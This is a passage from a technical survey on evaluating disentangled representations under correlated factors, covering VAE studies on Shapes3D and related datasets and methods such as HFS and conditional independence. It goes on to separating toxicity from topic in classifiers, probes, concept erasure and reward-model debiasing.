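Klotz and colleagues used a separate classifier to flag doubtful pairs, then inspected the flagged pairs by hand. For synCOCO, they inspected every pair they kept. This was necessary, since they rejected 36% of the 2,504 pairs that had passed the classifier, mostly because part of the object was still visible.

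For synCUB, they inspected only the pairs that a classifier had flagged, which made up 54% of those generated, and removed 4% of all pairs. In a later blind check of 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs, they rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones. They treat 10.7% as an upper limit on the remaining errors, but this may be too low. The two rates imply that about 16% of all generated pairs were faulty. Since the original inspection removed only 4%, roughly 12% of the final set may be faulty.

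Klotz and colleagues also measured how often detection changed for attributes that the edit should not have affected. It changed in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. They call these rates low, but one in five is substantial for a yes-or-no measure. The changes do not necessarily inflate TAPAScore, because changes in opposite directions cancel. However, one cannot tell from these rates whether the edit altered another attribute or the features mix the two attributes.

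A control can help separate these explanations. The evaluator asks the editing model to reproduce each image without changing any attribute, and measures how many features change anyway. This gives a baseline for the side effects of editing itself. Detecting the side effects of a particular change, such as a new breast pattern that also alters the wings, requires people to compare the two images on every listed attribute without knowing which attribute the edit targeted. Recomputing the score on only the pairs where the targeted attribute alone changed shows how much the faulty edits contributed.

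## Diagnosing models trained on correlated data

Joshi and colleagues held the encoders fixed and showed that correlation in the test data can by itself change a score. If a trained model still scores badly when the factors vary independently, the fault is probably in the encoder. The evaluator then has to find out which factors are affected, whether the encoder has mixed or lost them, and whether they can be separated again.

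### Why a mixed model fits better

Träuble and colleagues proved that if a variational autoencoder's prior (the distribution it assumes for its codes) makes the codes independent, the model can match correlated data perfectly only by mixing the factors.

The proof assumes that the model first turns its codes into factor values, using a smooth invertible function, and then turns the factor values into images exactly as the real process does. The model can then be wrong only about how often each combination of factors occurs. Write p\*(c) for the distribution of the factors in the data and p_θ(c) for the distribution the model generates. The argument has three steps:

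1. The mismatch between real and generated images equals the mismatch between the two factor distributions, D(p\*(x) ‖ p_θ(x)) = D(p\*(c) ‖ p_θ(c)). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the distributions are identical.
2. If the model is disentangled, it computes each factor from a single code. Independent codes then produce independent factors. The real factors are dependent, so D is greater than zero.
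3. If some smooth invertible function turns the real factor distribution into the prior, a model that uses the inverse of this function has D = 0. By step 2, its codes must mix the factors.

The equality in step 1 holds if each image determines its factors. If several combinations of factors can produce the same image, the mismatch between images may be smaller than the mismatch between factors. The proof implies only that the best-fitting models are mixed, not that every mixed model fits well.

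The pressure to mix the factors grows with the strength of their correlation. The smallest possible penalty for a disentangled model is the mutual information between the factors. For two normally distributed factors with correlation ρ, this is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), or 0.74 bits per image at ρ = 0.8 but only 0.03 bits at ρ = 0.2. Training balances this penalty against other terms, so weak correlations should have little effect.

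### The study of 4,260 models

Träuble and colleagues tested this on three image datasets: dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, which shows a robot arm. They correlated one pair of factors at a time and left the others independent. With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they drew training images with probability

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / (2σ²)).

A smaller σ gives a stronger correlation. For factors with many evenly spaced values, the settings of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 give correlations of roughly 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16.

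For each dataset and correlation strength, they trained 180 models with ten codes each, one for each combination of six kinds of variational autoencoder, six regularisation settings and five random seeds. In total, they trained 2,880 models without labels and another 1,380 to test a form of weak supervision.

To measure mixing, they trained gradient boosted trees to predict the factors from the codes and recorded how important each code was for each factor. An invented example shows how the pairwise entanglement score works:

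| | Object size | Viewing angle | Wall colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Code 2 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Code 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Each entry gives the strength of a link between a code and a factor. Raising a threshold removes the links from weakest to strongest, and the score for two factors is the threshold at which they stop being connected. Size and viewing angle have a score of 0.41 because they stay connected through code 1 until the threshold passes that value. Size and wall colour separate at 0.02. Two factors can also be connected through a third, so a high score does not always mean that they share a code.

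The table shows the average score for the correlated pair:

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: object colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shapes3D: object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | Not tested | Not tested |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
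| MPI3D: the arm's two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

In the first Shapes3D experiment, the median score of the other pairs stayed at 0.08 or 0.09, so the mixing was specific to the correlated factors. The mixing occurred with all six methods and was already clear at σ = 0.4, only a moderate correlation. FactorVAE, which penalises dependence between codes, had the lowest score without correlation (0.03) and the highest under strong correlation (0.48).

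The effect was much smaller on dSprites and MPI3D, partly because the models did not separate even independent factors well. When Träuble and colleagues based the score on mutual information instead of tree importance, the correlated MPI3D pair scored 0.54 under strong correlation, while the other pairs had a median of 0.25. Comparing these two numbers overstates the effect of correlation, because the same pair scored 0.49 in models trained on uncorrelated data. The best baseline for a suspicious pair is therefore the same pair in a model trained on uncorrelated data, if one is available.

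### Why an average can miss a mixed pair

Träuble and colleagues also computed the standard disentanglement scores over all factors. These showed no clear trend with correlation strength, whether or not the test data were correlated. When computed over only the two correlated factors, DCI disentanglement varied with correlation strength, while the other scores showed weak trends or none.

DCI averages over codes, which explains part of this. Suppose a model has six factors and six codes. Four codes each represent one factor, and the other two each depend equally on both correlated factors. Each mixed code scores 1 − log₆ 2 = 0.61, so the average over all six codes is 0.87. If the score is computed on only the correlated pair, it is 0. A drop from 1 to 0.87 is easy to miss when scores vary by more than that between random seeds.

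*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on uncorrelated data of models trained with one, two or three correlated pairs of factors. On Shapes3D, the median DCI of a β-VAE, a common type of variational autoencoder, was 0.71 without correlation and 0.72 with one strongly correlated pair. It fell to 0.56 with two pairs and 0.37 with three. On dSprites, a single pair lowered it from 0.32 to 0.10. A drop in an average score can therefore reveal that a model has failed to separate correlated factors, but a stable average does not show that it has separated every pair.

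Shapes3D has six factors, which can be split into three pairs. Complete mixing within each pair would still give a score of 0.61, so the observed 0.37 suggests that some codes also mix factors from different pairs. A table of pairwise scores would show which ones.

Ten factors form 45 pairs, and the highest of 45 scores will look suspicious in almost any model. A pair that scores high across several random seeds is more likely to be mixed than one that scores high in only a single run.

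### Reading traversals and importance tables

A latent traversal is a visual check. The evaluator encodes an image, changes one code in steps while keeping the others fixed, and decodes each version. If the code represents one factor, only that factor should change in the decoded images.

Träuble and colleagues traversed the latent codes of the Shapes3D model with the best overall DCI among the 180 trained at σ = 0.2. Two of its codes each changed both object size and viewing angle, one in the combination that was common in the training data and the other in the opposite combination. These two directions are the long and short axes of the cloud of training points. This fits an earlier result they cite, that variational autoencoders tend to align their codes with the principal axes of the data. Traversals of the best model trained at σ = 0.7 showed no such mixing.

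The second code is easy to overlook. For two normally distributed factors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, moving one standard deviation along the long axis changes each factor by 0.95 standard deviations, while moving one standard deviation along the short axis changes each by only 0.32. If a code has a faint effect on two factors, an evaluator should therefore extend the traversal and repeat it from several starting images before dismissing the effect as noise.

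Traversals test the decoder, while an importance table shows what someone can read from the encoder. Three patterns in the table are worth knowing:

- If two codes are both important for the same two factors, as in the invented example, the encoder has probably mixed them.
- If two codes are important for one factor and for nothing else, the encoder has probably stored that factor twice.
- If a factor's importance is spread thinly over many codes, the encoder may have lost the factor.

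Another plot places each observation according to the two suspect codes and colours it by the true value of one factor. If the codes separate the two factors, the bands of equal colour run parallel to an axis. In the Shapes3D model they were slanted. Träuble and colleagues then encoded images of large objects at small viewing angles. At σ = 0.2, the most extreme mismatches are about 270,000 times rarer in the training data than matching values. The model reconstructed these images, and their codes fell roughly where the bands would lie if extended in a straight line. The model had therefore mixed the two factors without losing either, so it is plausible that the codes can be corrected after training.

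### Telling mixed codes from empty ones

A low score can also mean that the codes contain almost no information. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) analyses how this happens. A β-VAE is trained to minimise the error in reconstructing each image plus β times a penalty for codes that depart from the prior. Codes that don't depend on the image at all incur no penalty.

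Vu and colleagues prove that in a linear model with normally distributed variables, training with any β above 1 drives the encoder's weights to zero. The codes then contain no information about the factors, so MIG and SAP also fall to zero. The threshold is sharp because their linear decoder can add noise with any covariance, so the noise alone can reproduce the distribution of the observations without the codes.

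Image decoders usually treat the noise in each pixel separately, so they still need the codes. The decline was therefore more gradual when Vu and colleagues trained deep networks on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D with β between 1 and 256. MIG and SAP peaked at intermediate values of β and fell at higher ones. Adding a second reconstruction penalty improved the images and the scores at high β. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping information in the codes does not ensure that each code represents one factor.

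MIG cannot distinguish the two faults. If the factors are independent in the test data, it is 0 for codes that mix two factors equally and 0 for codes that contain nothing. Other checks can:

| Check on balanced data | Mixed codes | Empty codes |
|---|---|---|
| R² from all codes together | High | Near 0 |
| Reconstruction error | Normal | High |
| Mutual information with a factor | Spread over two or more codes | Near 0 for every code |
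| Traversal | Several factors change | Nothing changes |

The theory of Vu and colleagues assumes independent factors, but correlation could produce a combination of the two faults. The shorter axis of a correlated pair matters less for reconstruction, so a strong penalty would probably remove the information from its code first. That would leave one code for general "size", as in the merged encoder scored earlier, whose R² stayed high on correlated data. The missing information is much easier to detect on balanced data.

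### Correcting a model with a few labels

If the factors are mixed but still recoverable, a small labelled sample may be enough to separate them. Träuble and colleagues used the labels to find the two codes most important for the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from these codes to the factors, and replaced the codes with its predictions. The table gives the pairwise score for object size and viewing angle:

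| Labels | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the first 100 labels, about 0.02% of the dataset. But at σ = 0.2, even with 10,000 labels, the score stayed well above the 0.08 of models trained on uncorrelated data. More labels cannot help if the required correction is not linear. If the labelled examples are correlated too, the regression may also mix the factors to compensate for noise, as in Funke and colleagues' regression example.

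The linear correction fails if the mixing involves more than two codes, or if a factor has no natural order, such as colour. Träuble and colleagues therefore also tried a small neural network with 1,000 labels from uncorrelated data. At σ = 0.2, it lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle. For size and viewing angle, it reached 0.26, a worse score than linear regression achieved with 100 labels.

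### Training on pairs of images

Träuble and colleagues got better results with weak supervision, training 360 models on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, with no label for which one. For each pair, the method treats the code that changes most as the one that should differ and averages the others across the two images. A code that mixes size and viewing angle does badly under this rule, because it changes whenever either factor does.

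The pairs followed the correlation in the data, so if object size changed, its new value came from the sizes that were likely at that viewing angle. Most changes were therefore small. Even so, many models reached a perfect DCI score at every correlation strength. This is strong evidence of disentanglement despite the problem with averages, because a score of 1 rules out the mixed pair of factors that is still possible at 0.87.

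Another 1,020 models used pairs in which a correlated factor could sometimes change freely, as if an experimenter had intervened, and the results were similar. The main difficulty is getting such pairs. Neighbouring video frames may approximate them, but it is impossible to photograph the same person with a different age or sex and everything else unchanged.

### Training for a rectangular support

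Roth and colleagues use neither labels nor pairs. They assume that every combination of factor values is possible, however rare, and train the codes to have the same property. In each batch of images, they take every value of code i and every value of code j, form all combinations, and measure how far each combination is from the nearest real observation. The penalty is the largest such distance, summed over all pairs of codes:

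Σᵢ<ⱼ max₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ minₙ ‖(a, b) − (ẑᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾, ẑⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾)‖,

where a and b are values of the two codes and n runs over the images in the batch. For example, if a batch contains the code pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the missing combination (0, 1) is at a distance of 1 from its nearest neighbour. A model could avoid the penalty by giving every image the same codes, so training also requires it to reconstruct the images.

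The penalty, called HFS, can replace the β-VAE's penalty or supplement it. These are the median DCI scores on uncorrelated Shapes3D test data:

| Correlation in the training data | β-VAE | HFS alone | β-VAE with HFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| One pair | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Two pairs | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Three pairs | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One factor correlated with all others | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

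HFS helped most when combined with the older penalty, but it did not remove the effect of correlation. In the last setting, it raised the score only from 0.11 to 0.16 on dSprites and from 0.12 to 0.16 on MPI3D, so these models remained far from disentangled.

Very strong correlations are likely to cause problems because the penalty is computed on one batch at a time. Suppose two binary factors agree 99% of the time. Then 73% of 64-image batches lack a particular rare combination, and in those batches the penalty raises the loss of an encoder that copies both factors correctly. At 90% agreement, only 4% of batches lack that combination.

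Roth and colleagues also suggest using the penalty to choose between models when no labels are available. In their experiments, it predicted DCI and other scores on test data, though less well when the training correlation was strong. It is a reasonable way to narrow down candidates, but it cannot detect mixing that leaves the support rectangular.

Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, do not require a rectangular support. Their method, Cliff, looks for values of a factor at which the density of the data jumps, whatever the values of the other factors. The theory allows correlated factors but guarantees recovery only of the interval between jumps that a factor falls in, not its exact value. On Shapes3D, Cliff averaged 0.80 on DCI, compared with 0.71 for a β-VAE with HFS. Roth and colleagues reported a median of 0.91 for that same combination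 on the uncorrelated version of the dataset. Since the two reported scores for the β-VAE with HFS differ by 0.2, it is hard to conclude much from Cliff's lead of about 0.1.

Some larger models use a similar idea. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* uses a diffusion model as its decoder and a second, pretrained diffusion model to check whether images look realistic. Training swaps codes between two images and requires the result to look realistic, so every combination of codes has to be possible. The method achieved a higher DCI than the other attribute methods in the paper's comparison, but DCI averages over all factors, which could have hidden partial mixing in one pair of factors.

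### Making codes independent given a factor

When labels are available during training, Funke and colleagues propose requiring two codes to be independent among examples that share a value of one factor, and also among examples that share a value of the other. Correlated factors can satisfy this condition. The encoder that copies A and B satisfies it, because one of its codes is constant once A or B is fixed. The encoder that records A and whether A and B agree satisfies it when A is fixed but not when B is fixed, because each code then determines the other. The method also needs a loss for predicting the factors, since codes that carry no information would satisfy the condition.

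The method enforces the condition by shuffling one factor's codes among images that have the same label for the other factor. A second network learns to distinguish shuffled from original combinations, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable.

Funke and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, after selecting images so that being male and smiling correlated at 0.8. The scores below come from models with one code per attribute, tested on uncorrelated data, while the error rates come from models with ten codes, tested on data with the same correlation as the training data.

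| Training objective | DCI | MIG | Errors on the two common combinations | Errors on the two rare combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the labels | 0.46 | 0.51 | 4% and 5% | 33% and 49% |
| Also make the codes independent | 0.60 | 0.46 | 24% and 28% | 11% and 26% |
| Also make them conditionally independent | 0.81 | 0.67 | 9% and 9% | 19% and 25% |

Requiring plain independence improves the DCI score, but the errors on common combinations show that it also destroys much of the information. If both attributes are balanced, the overall error rates on correlated data are about 8% with no independence requirement, 25% with plain independence and 10% with conditional independence. On data with all four combinations equally common, they are 23%, 22% and 16%. Compared with no requirement, conditional independence therefore raises the error rate by two percentage points on correlated data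 and lowers it by seven when the correlation is absent. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores were close to 1 for all three objectives, so they could not be used to tell the objectives apart.

The method works only for factors with discrete values, and someone has to decide which correlations the model should ignore. It can also fail if the labels are too coarse. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, give the example of sensor data labelled "walking" or "running". Walking includes both strolling and brisk walking, and some people rarely walk briskly, so pace and identity are still correlated among examples labelled "walking". Forcing the codes to be independent within that label removes information about pace or identity, although pace helps distinguish a brisk walk from a run.

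Hu and Chen's method clusters the codes during training to find such subgroups and requires independence within each cluster instead. On seven datasets, it was on average 7.8% more accurate than the best competing method when correlations changed or the test data came from a new source. To check for the same problem in an existing model, an evaluator can label a sample more finely and compare the error rates for strolling and brisk walking.

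## Separating toxicity from topic in language evaluations

Toxicity is a coarse label that covers both insults to football commentators and attacks on a religion. A toxic comment is commonly defined as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Companies use classifiers to find such comments, and researchers look for a toxicity concept in the activations of language models. Toxic and non-toxic examples usually differ in topic too, so a classifier, a probe or a single feature can appear to detect toxicity when it mainly detects the topic.

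### How toxicity becomes correlated with topic, identity and dialect

Much of the correlation between toxicity and topic comes from how researchers collect comments. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. A random sample would contain few examples, so dataset creators search where they expect abuse. One widely used collection of 16,165 tweets came from such searches, and many were sexist remarks about women as football commentators. "Commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in it. In a collection closer to a random sample, the top ten were swear words, slurs and insults.

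Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the first collection and applied it to 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% of the 500 were. In the first collection, two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could also succeed by recognising a person's style. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports that searching with a fixed list of toxic words is still typical and makes the samples less diverse.

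Words for identities can become associated with toxicity in the same way. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in their test set, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic. Early classifiers trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

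To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 non-toxic passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. On 77,000 short sentences built from templates, the average AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding random passages instead lowered it to 0.946. On ordinary comments, AUC went from 0.960 to 0.959, so testing only on those would have given no reason to prefer the corrected classifier.

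The Civil Comments dataset is larger and has labels for the identities each comment mentions. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) report in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that 8.0% of its 1.8 million comments are toxic. The share is 13.7% for comments that mention women, 15.0% for men, 21.3% for transgender people and 28.4% for homosexual people. It is also high, at 22.8%, for comments that mention heterosexual people, which suggests that toxicity is correlated partly with sexuality as a topic and not only with attacks on a minority.

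Annotators also add correlations. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews evidence of bias against dialects, including a study in which classifiers were up to two times more likely to flag tweets in African American English. In one study it cites, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning its author's probable dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a popular toxicity classifier scored texts in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as texts in Standard American English.

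A ratio of averages may partly reflect differences in what the texts are about. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, reduced this problem by comparing paired versions of texts in two dialects. They tested reward models, which score a language model's responses by predicting how much people would prefer them. The models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the versions in the African American dialect. Toxicity filters can also worsen the imbalance for later models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes how they disproportionately remove this dialect from training data, where it makes up as little as 0.007% of documents in some major datasets.

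Annotator errors are harder to handle than biased sampling because they affect the test as well as the classifier. Suppose 10% of texts in each of two dialects are toxic, but annotators wrongly mark a tenth of the harmless texts in one dialect as toxic. Then 19% of the texts in that dialect are labeled toxic, and a perfect detector appears to miss 9 of every 19. Balancing the data does not fix this, so people who know the dialect need to relabel the texts.

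### A topic detector that looks like a toxicity detector

Suppose that 80% of toxic texts and 20% of non-toxic texts are about sport, and that a dataset contains 1,000 of each:

| | Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 800 | 200 |
| Other topics | 200 | 800 |

A feature that is active on every sport text and on nothing else predicts toxicity correctly in 1,600 of 2,000 cases, or 80%. Within sport, it marks every text as toxic, so it is correct on all the toxic texts and none of the non-toxic ones, an average of 50%. Within the other topics, it marks every text as non-toxic, and the average is again 50%. This average must give toxic and non-toxic texts equal weight, because 80% of sport texts are toxic and plain accuracy within sport is still 80%. Splitting the data by topic is therefore not enough to show that the feature tracks topic rather than toxicity.

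The feature would probably also get the wrong name. Researchers often name a feature after reading the texts on which it is most active, and here about eight in ten of those would be toxic. If someone then used the label "toxic comments" to predict whether the feature is active on more texts from the same dataset, they would be right 80% of the time.

Probes are harder to judge because they can combine direct evidence of toxicity with evidence from the topic. Suppose the activations contain a number that measures toxicity. Within every topic, this number is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 for toxic texts and −1 for non-toxic ones. A probe that uses only this number should call a text toxic when the number is above 0. The most accurate probe for the dataset also uses the topic, lowering the threshold to −0.69 for sport and raising it to 0.69 for everything else.

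| Measure | Topic only | Toxicity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the same mix of topics | 80% | 84% | 89% |
| Accuracy when half of each class is about sport | 50% | 84% | 79% |
| Accuracy when the mix is reversed | 20% | 84% | 69% |
| Accuracy on the worst combination | 0% | 84% | 62% |
| AUC within one topic | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUC for toxic texts on other topics against non-toxic sport | 0 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

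The probe that uses both toxicity and topic performs best of the three on a held-out test set with the same mix, so this test does not reveal the problem with relying on topic. AUC within one topic does not reveal it either, because the probe shifts the scores of all sport texts by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. The problem appears only when harmless sport texts are ranked against toxic texts on other topics.

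Besides predicting toxicity accurately, a feature described as "the toxicity feature" should distinguish toxic from non-toxic texts within each topic and respond equally to equally toxic texts on different topics. The word "the" also implies that no other feature carries the same information, which testing one feature cannot show.

### Testing toxicity separately from topic

The first step is to count the texts in every combination of toxicity and topic, as in the first table, but this reveals empty cells only for topics already listed. To find unlisted topics, Wiegand and colleagues rank words by pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more common a word is among toxic texts than overall. For "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, this is log₂(3/0.5) = 2.6 bits, while for "atheist" it is slightly negative. Rare words can get high values by chance, so the ranking needs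 a minimum count. High-ranking words that are not themselves abusive indicate a topic, source or author to add to the table.

The next step is to score within and between topics. Borkan and colleagues propose three versions of AUC for each group of comments:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and non-toxic comments within the group.
- **BPSN AUC** compares non-toxic comments in the group with toxic comments outside it. It is low if the classifier tends to flag harmless comments in the group.
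- **BNSP AUC** compares toxic comments in the group with non-toxic comments outside it. It is low if the classifier tends to miss toxicity in the group.

With sport as the group, the probe that uses both kinds of evidence gets 0.92, 0.67 and 0.99. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) computes the same measures for 16 classifiers and combines them across identities. The best classifier gets 0.88, 0.90 and 0.96, compared with an overall AUC of 0.98, although the overall figure also covers other labels, such as threats. Its low subgroup AUC suggests that, besides a shift in scores, it is worse at telling toxic from non-toxic comments when both mention an identity.

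Matched pairs of texts give more direct evidence. Some pairs should change the topic and keep the toxicity, and others should change the toxicity and keep the topic. A topic detector responds to every pair of the first kind and to none of the second. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the first kind, in which toxicity classifiers labeled "Some people are gay" toxic but not "Some people are straight".

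HateCheck, a published set of test cases, includes examples close to the second kind, with the same slur or swear word in hateful and harmless sentences. Sabadin and colleagues report that four models correctly classified only about 18–40% of the harmless sentences in which people reclaim a slur, but almost all of the harmless sentences with ordinary swearing. They also tested five newer open systems on such contrasts in 11 languages, and the systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 system-language combinations.

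However, constructed sentences are usually simple. Borkan and colleagues found more bias on real comments than on templates, so evaluations should use matched texts in addition to ordinary ones.

A probe should also be tested on a different mix of topics from the one it was fitted on. This can be done by reweighting or resampling existing texts, if every combination of topic and toxicity is reasonably common, or by using a different dataset. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the sport-heavy tweets. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80.5 on that collection and between 53 and 62 on five others. Classifiers trained on either of the two largest collections, which were closer to random samples, scored about 85 on the other. Datasets also differ in their sources and definitions of abuse, so topic may not explain the whole drop.

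The same check is useful for other concepts. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested linear probes and other methods for detecting language models' false statements, and all of them did worse when the entities in a question often occurred together.

Finally, the evaluator should report results for the worst group. On Civil Comments, the *WILDS* (2020) benchmark uses the lowest accuracy on toxic or non-toxic comments across eight identity groups. On this benchmark, *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports an accuracy of 44.0% on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, so the classifier wrongly flagged 56% of them. The evaluator should report missed toxic comments as well as false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues point out that if a report includes only false alarms, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated.

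The lowest accuracy observed across many groups is also biased downwards. If a classifier is 80% accurate on each of 16 groups and each has 100 independent test examples, the lowest observed accuracy will average about 73%. A fresh sample from the apparently worst group gives a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

### Why erasing one concept can damage the other

One way to test whether a model uses the concept of toxicity is to erase it from the model's activations and see what changes. A common method, INLP, fits a linear probe for the concept, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. Kumar and colleagues prove that a linear probe can use the wrong codes even without noise, and show that when it does, INLP removes the wrong information.

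Suppose code 1 is toxicity, t, and code 2 is topic, u. Because the two are correlated, the probe for toxicity reads 2t + u. Removing this direction changes the codes to

(t − 2u)/5 and (4u − 2t)/5.

Both codes are now multiples of t − 2u. Some information about toxicity remains, some information about topic is lost, and the code for topic depends on toxicity. For example, a classifier that labels a text as sport when code 2 is positive would misclassify a sport text with u = 1 and t = 3, because its code 2 is −0.4. A second round of removal along the remaining direction would leave both codes at zero.

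Kumar and colleagues tested concept erasure on classifiers that did not use the concept being erased, so correct erasure should have left their accuracy unchanged. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept to erase was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation words and contradictions were correlated in the data, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. On two Twitter tasks, where the concept was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%.

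Stopping erasure early was also unsafe. In a synthetic task, erasure stopped when accuracy first fell, and by then changing the concept shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. A loss of accuracy after erasure is therefore not evidence that the original classifier used the concept. The alternative, training a model to defeat a concept probe, did not fully remove the concept in the paper's experiments.

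When toxicity and topic are correlated, no algorithm can erase all linear information about toxicity and leave topic intact. If topic is intact, a probe can still use it to predict toxicity with 80% accuracy. To stop linear probes from predicting toxicity, the algorithm must give every code the same average among toxic and non-toxic texts. A topic code that is 1 for sport and −1 otherwise averages 0.6 among the toxic texts and −0.6 among the others, so the algorithm has to change it. Erasing topic damages toxicity in the same way. On balanced data the averages are equal, so an algorithm can erase either concept without damaging the other.

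To check a classifier after erasure, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy on the rare combinations) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on them)|.

The clean classifier is trained on texts with only one value of the unwanted concept, for example only sport texts, so that it cannot use topic to predict toxicity. The probe that used both topic and toxicity scores |1 − 62/84| = 0.26, and the one that used only toxicity scores 0. A clean classifier trained on sport texts might miss forms of toxicity that occur only in other topics, so it is worth training one on each topic.

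### Debiasing reward models

Reward models can likewise learn to prefer long or flattering responses if these are common among the responses people chose. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, address this with an identifiability theorem. They assume that an invertible function generates each text from hidden factors, and that the evaluator knows a surrogate S for the unwanted property, such as response length. Factors independent of S form the wanted block, and the rest form the unwanted block.

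The theorem requires that, for any event that depends on the unwanted block, at least two values of S give the event different probabilities. A model that matches the data then recovers the wanted block up to an invertible transformation. The factors can depend on each other, and two values of S may be enough. Individual factors remain unidentified, but a reward model can use the block as a whole. In simulations, a nonlinear regression between the true and recovered blocks gave an average R² of 0.83.

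Ng and colleagues then trained reward models on text. In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right" mostly accompanied correct answers in the training data. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. They varied both correlations in the test data and recorded the worst accuracy:

| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted block only | 0.63 | 0.60 |
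| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Earlier debiasing method | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Discarding the unwanted block accounted for less than half of the gain on the shoe reviews. A reward model trained on both blocks together reached 0.55, and discarding the unwanted block raised this to 0.60. It also lowered a measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15, so the separation reduced the model's reliance on colour and size.

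The theorem also does not seem to cover this test. It requires every factor in the wanted block to be independent of S, but if S records whether a review mentions colour or size, sentiment depends on S in the training data and so belongs to the unwanted block. Toxicity would have the same problem if topic were the surrogate. As with the binary factors A and B, an independence penalty would allow a code that records whether toxicity and topic agree, even though that code mixes the two. The method therefore needs training data in which the wanted concept is independent of the surrogate.

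### When the topic is part of what makes a text toxic

Fully separating toxicity from topic may seem the wrong goal, since the topic can determine whether a text is toxic. "They can't drive" is harmless when said about learner drivers but insulting when said about an ethnic group. Wiegand and colleagues describe abuse that relies on such stereotypes and contains no abusive words, which a detector would miss if it ignored who the text was about.

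The functional definition of disentanglement allows an encoder to use words that reveal the topic to work out whether a text is toxic. It requires only that the code for toxicity stay the same when the topic changes and the toxicity does not. Replacing learner drivers with an ethnic group changes both the topic and the toxicity, so the code should change too. Annotators therefore have to relabel each edited text, because a test that assumes the old label still holds can penalise a correct detector.

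For some labels, the topic is part of the definition. Civil Comments has a label for identity attacks, which by definition refer to an identity. The table cell for identity attacks without such a reference is therefore empty, and no data could show whether a feature responds to the attack independently of the reference. The evaluator can still test whether the feature distinguishes attacks from other comments that refer to an identity, or replace the label with two factors, hostility and target, that can vary separately.

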